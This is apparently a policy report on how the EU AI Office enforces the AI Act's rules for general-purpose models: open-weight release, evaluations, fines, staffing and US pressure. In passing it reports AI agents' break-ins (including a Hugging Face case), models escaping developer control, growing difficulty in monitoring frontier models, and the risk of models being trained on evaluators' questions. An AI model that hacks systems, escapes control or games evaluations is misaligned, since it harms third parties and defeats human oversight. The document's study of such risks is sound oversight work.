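A developer can also release a model in stages. The Code suggests giving access to vetted users first and withholding the weights at the start. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April and has promised to open it later. Mistral offered a public preview of Large 4 for three weeks before it released the weights. These delays may have had commercial or technical reasons, but they give a developer time to find faults while it can still fix them. The strongest objection to previews is that users can't retrain the model,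 so a preview shows little about what people will do when they can. A developer would learn more by giving the weights to a few trusted testers and asking them to remove the safeguards.

The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting American developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly publish capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. The Code already requires outside evaluators in most cases, though not their approval. But an evaluation can only measure what people know how to do with a model at the time. If better tools or training methods appear a year later, the published weights may become more dangerous, and the evaluators can't take back their approval. The Code's safety margin is supposed to allow for such improvements, so it should be larger for an open release.

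Anthropic is closest to wanting a restriction above a certain capability level. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a more cautious approach than Huang, and its head of international, Guillaume Princen, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". The Centre for Future Generations calls for specialised rules because nobody can recall published weights. The Code sets no general capability limit on open release, but its stopping rule can prevent a signatory from openly releasing a dangerous model.

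The strongest argument against restricting the release of weights is that other developers may not follow the restriction. If a European company withheld its weights and a Chinese company published a similar model four months later, Europe would face most of the same risk without an open model of its own. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are public.

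This reply is much weaker for the first open model to reach a dangerous level. Withholding that model would give defenders several more months, because no comparable model would yet be available. Restricting a model clearly weaker than one already available for download would achieve little.

The imagined model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be in either position, since its compute alone doesn't show how capable it is. Before publishing anything, its developer should let independent testers try to remove the safeguards and should compare the results with those for the best open models. If the model is the first with a dangerous ability, the developer can still sell access through an API, where it can monitor use and switch the model off.

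## How the AI Office enforces the rules, and what it has done so far

The Commission, through the AI Office, is responsible for acting if a developer publishes a model it should have held back or gets any of the earlier steps wrong. The office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It sent companies formal questions that month and again in November, but no fine or formal evaluation of a model appears to have become public by 4 December.

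### From dialogue to fines

Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 give the Commission tools of increasing severity. The maximum for any fine in the table is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Step | When the Commission can use it | The provider's rights | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | At any time | To decline | None |
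| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess compliance, or when the scientific panel justifies a request | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline | Fine for not answering, or for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | When the information from requests is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Stated reasons, a deadline and a chance to object to the experts | Fine for refusing access |
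| Required changes (Article 93) | To enforce Articles 53 and 54, or to reduce a serious systemic risk after an evaluation | A hearing, except in urgent cases | Fine for not making the changes |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | A hearing, except in urgent cases | Fine for not complying |
| Fine (Article 101) | When a provider has broken the rules intentionally or negligently | Preliminary findings, time to reply, access to the file and court review | The fine itself |

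The Commission doesn't have to follow the steps in order. It can send a request without holding a dialogue first, and it can fine a company for ignoring the request without evaluating a model.

Cases can also start with a complaint. Under Article 89, companies that build on a model have the right to report its provider to the AI Office. When enforcement began, the office opened a channel for them and another for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A third channel is open to everyone but covers only the AI systems the office supervises, so a member of the public could use it to complain about a chatbot but not about the model behind it.

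### Whether a provider can ignore a "simple request"

The first formal requests had a confusing title. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the AI Office called each one a "Simple request for information".

As in EU competition law, providers of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises can decline to answer a simple request, and only a formal decision can compel them to reply, according to Mondaq. If they do answer a simple request, they can be liable for a fine if they mislead the office.

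The rules for models make no such distinction. Article 91, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, provides for one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also told a member of the European Parliament that requests would "become mandatory" in August.

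A model provider therefore has to answer the office's letter, whatever its title. The letter must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but it doesn't have to mention the fine for not answering, so a company that ignored it could claim that the title was misleading. That might help show that the company wasn't negligent, but the same company is unlikely to succeed with this claim again.

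A provider can let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible if their answer is wrong.

### Evaluating a model

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. It can then test the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may come from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access to the model through an API and access to source code.

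The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further by letting evaluators ask for the weights, the servers that host the model, and any access the provider's own employees have. Evaluators may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they use the model. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

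Two of the provisions deal with ways a company could undermine a test while appearing to cooperate. The Commission can set a minimum access speed, because a very slow connection could make thorough testing impossible. It can also require the company to switch off logging, so that the company can't see the evaluators' questions and train its model to do better on them.

When it chooses experts, the Commission has to consider whether they have shared owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. A provider can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent.

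This could exclude some of the most experienced testers, many of whom work with the leading developers. For example, Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both used METR to analyse their safety incidents. The regulation only requires the Commission to take contracts into account, so it could still appoint such an organisation, but the provider would have obvious grounds to object. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (*Lawfare*, 2026) describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the office's own staff.

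### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative, but oddly doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To order safety improvements, the Commission must first carry out an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without an evaluation, but a fine doesn't by itself make the model safer.

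Article 93 sets no such condition for taking a model off the market, a measure that only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article makes the most drastic measure easier to justify than an order to improve a filter. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU authorities have to act proportionately.

A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts, it can make the commitments binding and end the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

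Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page shows that model providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance law, including the right to know the reasons for a measure.

In urgent cases, the Commission may impose interim measures before opening proceedings, including blocking a model's release. It can do so only if it has made a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

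This power has a weak legal basis. It appears in the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted itself. None of the Act's articles on supervising or fining model providers mentions interim measures. Under the Act, the Commission was to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that might lead to a fine. A company whose release was blocked could argue that the Commission had instead given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that doing so quickly is only a matter of procedure.

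### How large a fine can be

Three per cent of €500 million is €15 million. Below that turnover, the fixed amount is the maximum, and above it the percentage is.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

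The fixed amount is 30% of turnover in the first row, which could ruin a small company. But it is a maximum, and fines must be proportionate to the infringement, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Freshfields interprets turnover as that of the whole group, so moving AI research into a subsidiary wouldn't help, as under the American state laws.

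Christoph also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore a request or refuse access. This seems to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for both as for breaking the Act's other rules. A company that expects a bad test result therefore can't lower its maximum fine by refusing evaluators access.

The article also mentions periodic penalty payments, which usually increase for each day that a company refuses to comply. But it mentions them only in the passage on setting the amount, and it gives the Commission the power only to impose fines. The Commission therefore probably could not charge by the day, although it can impose a higher fine for a longer infringement.

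When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the commitments a company has made, including those under the Code. Signing and following the Code could therefore help a company avoid a fine or receive a smaller one.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The provider can see the documents the findings mention, with trade secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file but may not show it to the provider.

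The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Every request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years in total, not counting time in court.

### The first requests

Mätzler dates the first information requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right for all of them, because Borak (2026), citing a Commission spokesman, reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that companies had already received requests.

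In its requests, the AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protected their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, these companies hadn't published the required summary of their training data or taken part in informal dialogues with the office.

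Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Press reports often combine these providers with the others, which gives the impression that the office questioned more than 30 companies about dangerous capabilities, though far fewer have safety duties under the Act.

The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the office didn't write to some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. In November, however, she said that the office had written to "all the main AI companies", according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She may not have counted some of the smaller developers as main companies. She also said that all the companies had replied about safety and that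 the office was analysing their answers.

The training-data requests are more likely than the safety questions to lead to an early fine. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, a duty that began in August 2025. A company without one could argue that it isn't a provider, or that its model is old enough for the transition period, but otherwise it has little to dispute. The safety answers are much harder to judge, because the AI Office needs its own view of what good testing looks like to decide whether a company's outside testing was good enough.

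### Questions about the summer's incidents

On 31 July, after OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their agents' break-ins, an official said the Commission would consider whether to "follow up more formally", according to Euronext.

In October, several outlets reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also cites Euronews and calls the office's action an investigation.

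These reports were probably about the August requests. Euronews quoted Virkkunen as saying the office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which matches the August safety questions. A request for information can lead to formal proceedings, but nobody has reported that the Commission has opened any.

On 6 November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents: how many had occurred, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen described the questions to four journalists in Lisbon three days later.

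ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

If the Commission learns of an incident from a newspaper, the company may have reported it late, which could breach Article 55, or it may not have noticed the incident, in which case the problem is with its monitoring. These call for different responses, and the November questions should help the AI Office tell which one happened.

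The AI Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This may be the most important question, because a company can't report what its model did, or correct it, if it can't follow what the model is doing. Much of the Code's approach after release relies on companies being able to follow what their models are doing.

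The Commission would find it hard to fine OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in itself. The break-in took place in July, before the Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August, so OpenAI could object that no penalty applied at the time. That objection wouldn't cover security failures that continued into August, or an incomplete answer to the November questions.

On 2 December, the Commission sent requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about apps that create fake nude images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The requests do not concern Chapter V of the AI Act.

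### Whether the office is too slow

In November, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) published an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They argue that systemic risk changed drastically in 2026, as models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and escaped their developers' control.

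According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its questions with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about compute and test results. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, itself campaigns for strict rules.

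The European Commission defends starting with technical compliance dialogues, which it calls its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. It said in advance that this approach would change little in August. It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

Dialogue makes sense because nobody has much experience of applying duties like these, and a company may explain a problem more openly in a conversation than in a letter its lawyers have checked for anything that could lead to a fine. Dialogue is also faster than a formal case, which matters for a small office.

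But dialogue only works if companies are willing to take part, and more than 30 had apparently neither published their summaries nor joined the talks. The talks are also private, so if the AI Office persuades a developer to improve its tests, outsiders can't tell, and other developers don't learn what the office expects.

The European Data Protection Board and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency have called for strong enforcement of AI rules (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

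The early enforcement of the Digital Services Act is a useful comparison. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and Christoph recounts that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but he considers the proceedings worthwhile because companies took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission use its powers.

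By that standard, the AI Office sent its first questions quickly. Before August, Christoph had suggested sending early requests to all the Code's signatories so that such requests would become a routine part of supervision, and the office did something similar within three weeks. The follow-up was slower. The first specific questions about the break-ins came 14 weeks after the official's remark on 31 July, although the facts of the Hugging Face case were public and unusually serious.

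The criticism will be much stronger if the answers lead to nothing public. The office could, for example, publish its general conclusions about outside testing without naming companies or revealing trade secrets. That would preserve most of the benefits of dialogue and still let other developers know what the office expects.

### How many people do the work

In the June 2026 parliamentary answer, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The size of the safety unit is the better measure of how many people can examine frontier models, because the total includes staff who promote AI research and the use of AI in business. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

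*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people in late July. This is probably the safety unit, and the lower figure is probably due to vacancies or a different way of counting.

A few days later, the Associated Press article *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) gave a third number, reporting that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That number is so close to the other figures that the article may have described the existing team as new. If all 38 were additional staff and joined the safety unit, the unit would have almost doubled.

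Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be four times the 40 who do this work, since the figure of 140 also includes staff with other duties.

The unit's forty people may be enough to read documents. If 5 to 15 companies have safety duties, as Farrell and Emborg estimate, the unit has about three to eight people for each. But these people also have to compare company frameworks, follow up incidents and keep track of new models, and a full evaluation would take several of them away from this work for weeks. The Digital Omnibus also made the office responsible for supervising some AI systems, and Christoph warns that this will stretch it further.

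The AI Office has appointed an outside lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and can call on the 60 members of the scientific panel. But they are advisers, and most have other jobs.

### Companies with nothing in Europe

Some of the companies that received requests are in Asia. If one of them ignored its request, the Commission could fine it but might not be able to collect the money. The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to enforce a fine, with help from member states. That works if the company has a bank account or an office in the EU, but the regulation contains no procedure for collecting from a company whose assets are all in China.

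The authorised representative doesn't solve this, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine only providers. Some companies may not have a representative anyway, because they are exempt or never appointed one.

The threat of losing access to the European market is a stronger form of pressure. A foreign developer that sells API access to European customers would lose that revenue if the Commission restricted its model, which should be enough to make most such companies answer a letter. The threat has much less effect on a developer that gives its model away and sells little in Europe.

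### Copies that people have already downloaded

Withdrawing a model works well when the developer runs it, because the developer can close European accounts within hours. After that, only people who disguise their location can use the model in Europe.

An order can't do the same for published weights. Article 93 applies to providers, and a website that hosts someone else's model isn't its provider. The Commission could ask the website to remove the files, but Chapter V gives it no power to force their removal. The Commission might be able to use another law, as it did with the app stores in December.

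Chapter V also does not apply to a European company that runs a downloaded copy. If the company has built the model into an AI system, the rules for systems may apply, and a national authority could act against a prohibited or high-risk use. But if someone uses the copy privately to plan an attack, the police would have to deal with it.

The Commission therefore has to act before publication if it wants to stop an open-weight model from spreading, and interim measures would be most useful then. It may not have enough evidence in time, because a signatory of the Code can submit its model report on the day of release and a developer that hasn't signed doesn't have to submit one.

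The compute notification arrives much earlier, often before training begins. If a developer that plans to publish its weights notifies the Commission, the AI Office could ask during the months of training how the developer will test the model without safeguards. A fine after publication would come too late to affect that model but might still influence the next one.

### Models that nobody has released

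The Commission can demand access only to models that the Act covers, and it is disputed whether these include models that a company uses only internally. The answer to the November question about which models caused the incidents may help settle this. If OpenAI's research model shares a pre-training run with a product on sale in Europe, the Commission could ask for access to the research model.

The implementing regulation lets evaluators ask for "internal access" to a model. This term describes how they access the model and doesn't extend the Act to additional models.

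In practice, the AI Office depends partly on companies volunteering access. According to KFGO, a Commission spokesman said in May 2026 that OpenAI had proactively offered access and that talks with Anthropic were good but less advanced. Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Voluntary access can begin before the legal question is settled, but the company decides what evaluators can see and can withdraw the offer if it dislikes the results.

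### Pressure from the United States

Most of the companies with the strongest models are American. McNeil reports that recent EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have irritated President Trump. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicts that the new powers will add to the tension between these companies and the Commission.

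So far, the Commission has asked about incidents that American authorities are also examining. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. On 26 October, it required Anthropic executives to testify. The FTC hasn't accused either company of breaking the law. Infobae also reports that a working group created by Trump has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

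This makes it harder for the US government to present the EU's questions as an attack on American business. It would be much more likely to respond to a large fine, or to an order to withdraw an American model that remained on sale in the United States. The Commission therefore has a political reason to prefer binding commitments, which can reduce a risk without a fine.

The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. EU leaders hope this will make a global agreement on AI easier, but Trump still controls the executive branch, including trade policy.

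The US government could also prevent an evaluation directly. In July, members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about American control over access to frontier models, according to White. If an order like June's ban on foreign users were in force when the AI Office asked for access, the company would have to disobey either the US government or the AI Office. The Commission could respond by restricting the model in Europe, but the American order would already have restricted it there.

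### Review by the courts

A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The risk of an increase should discourage weak appeals. The Court can also annul other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, but doesn't normally replace them with its own.

The first case is likely to concern how the Commission interprets the Act, as well as the amount of a fine. The Commission's enforcement relies on its guidelines, which don't bind the Court. A company could dispute the Commission's view that every version from one pre-training run is the same model, or that the Act covers some internal use. If the Court agreed with the company, the Commission could no longer apply that interpretation to any provider.

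The Commission may therefore choose its first case carefully. A case against a company that ignored a request or never published a training summary would be safer than one over OpenAI's research model, because the duty is clear and the facts are simple. But winning it would not settle the harder questions about frontier models.
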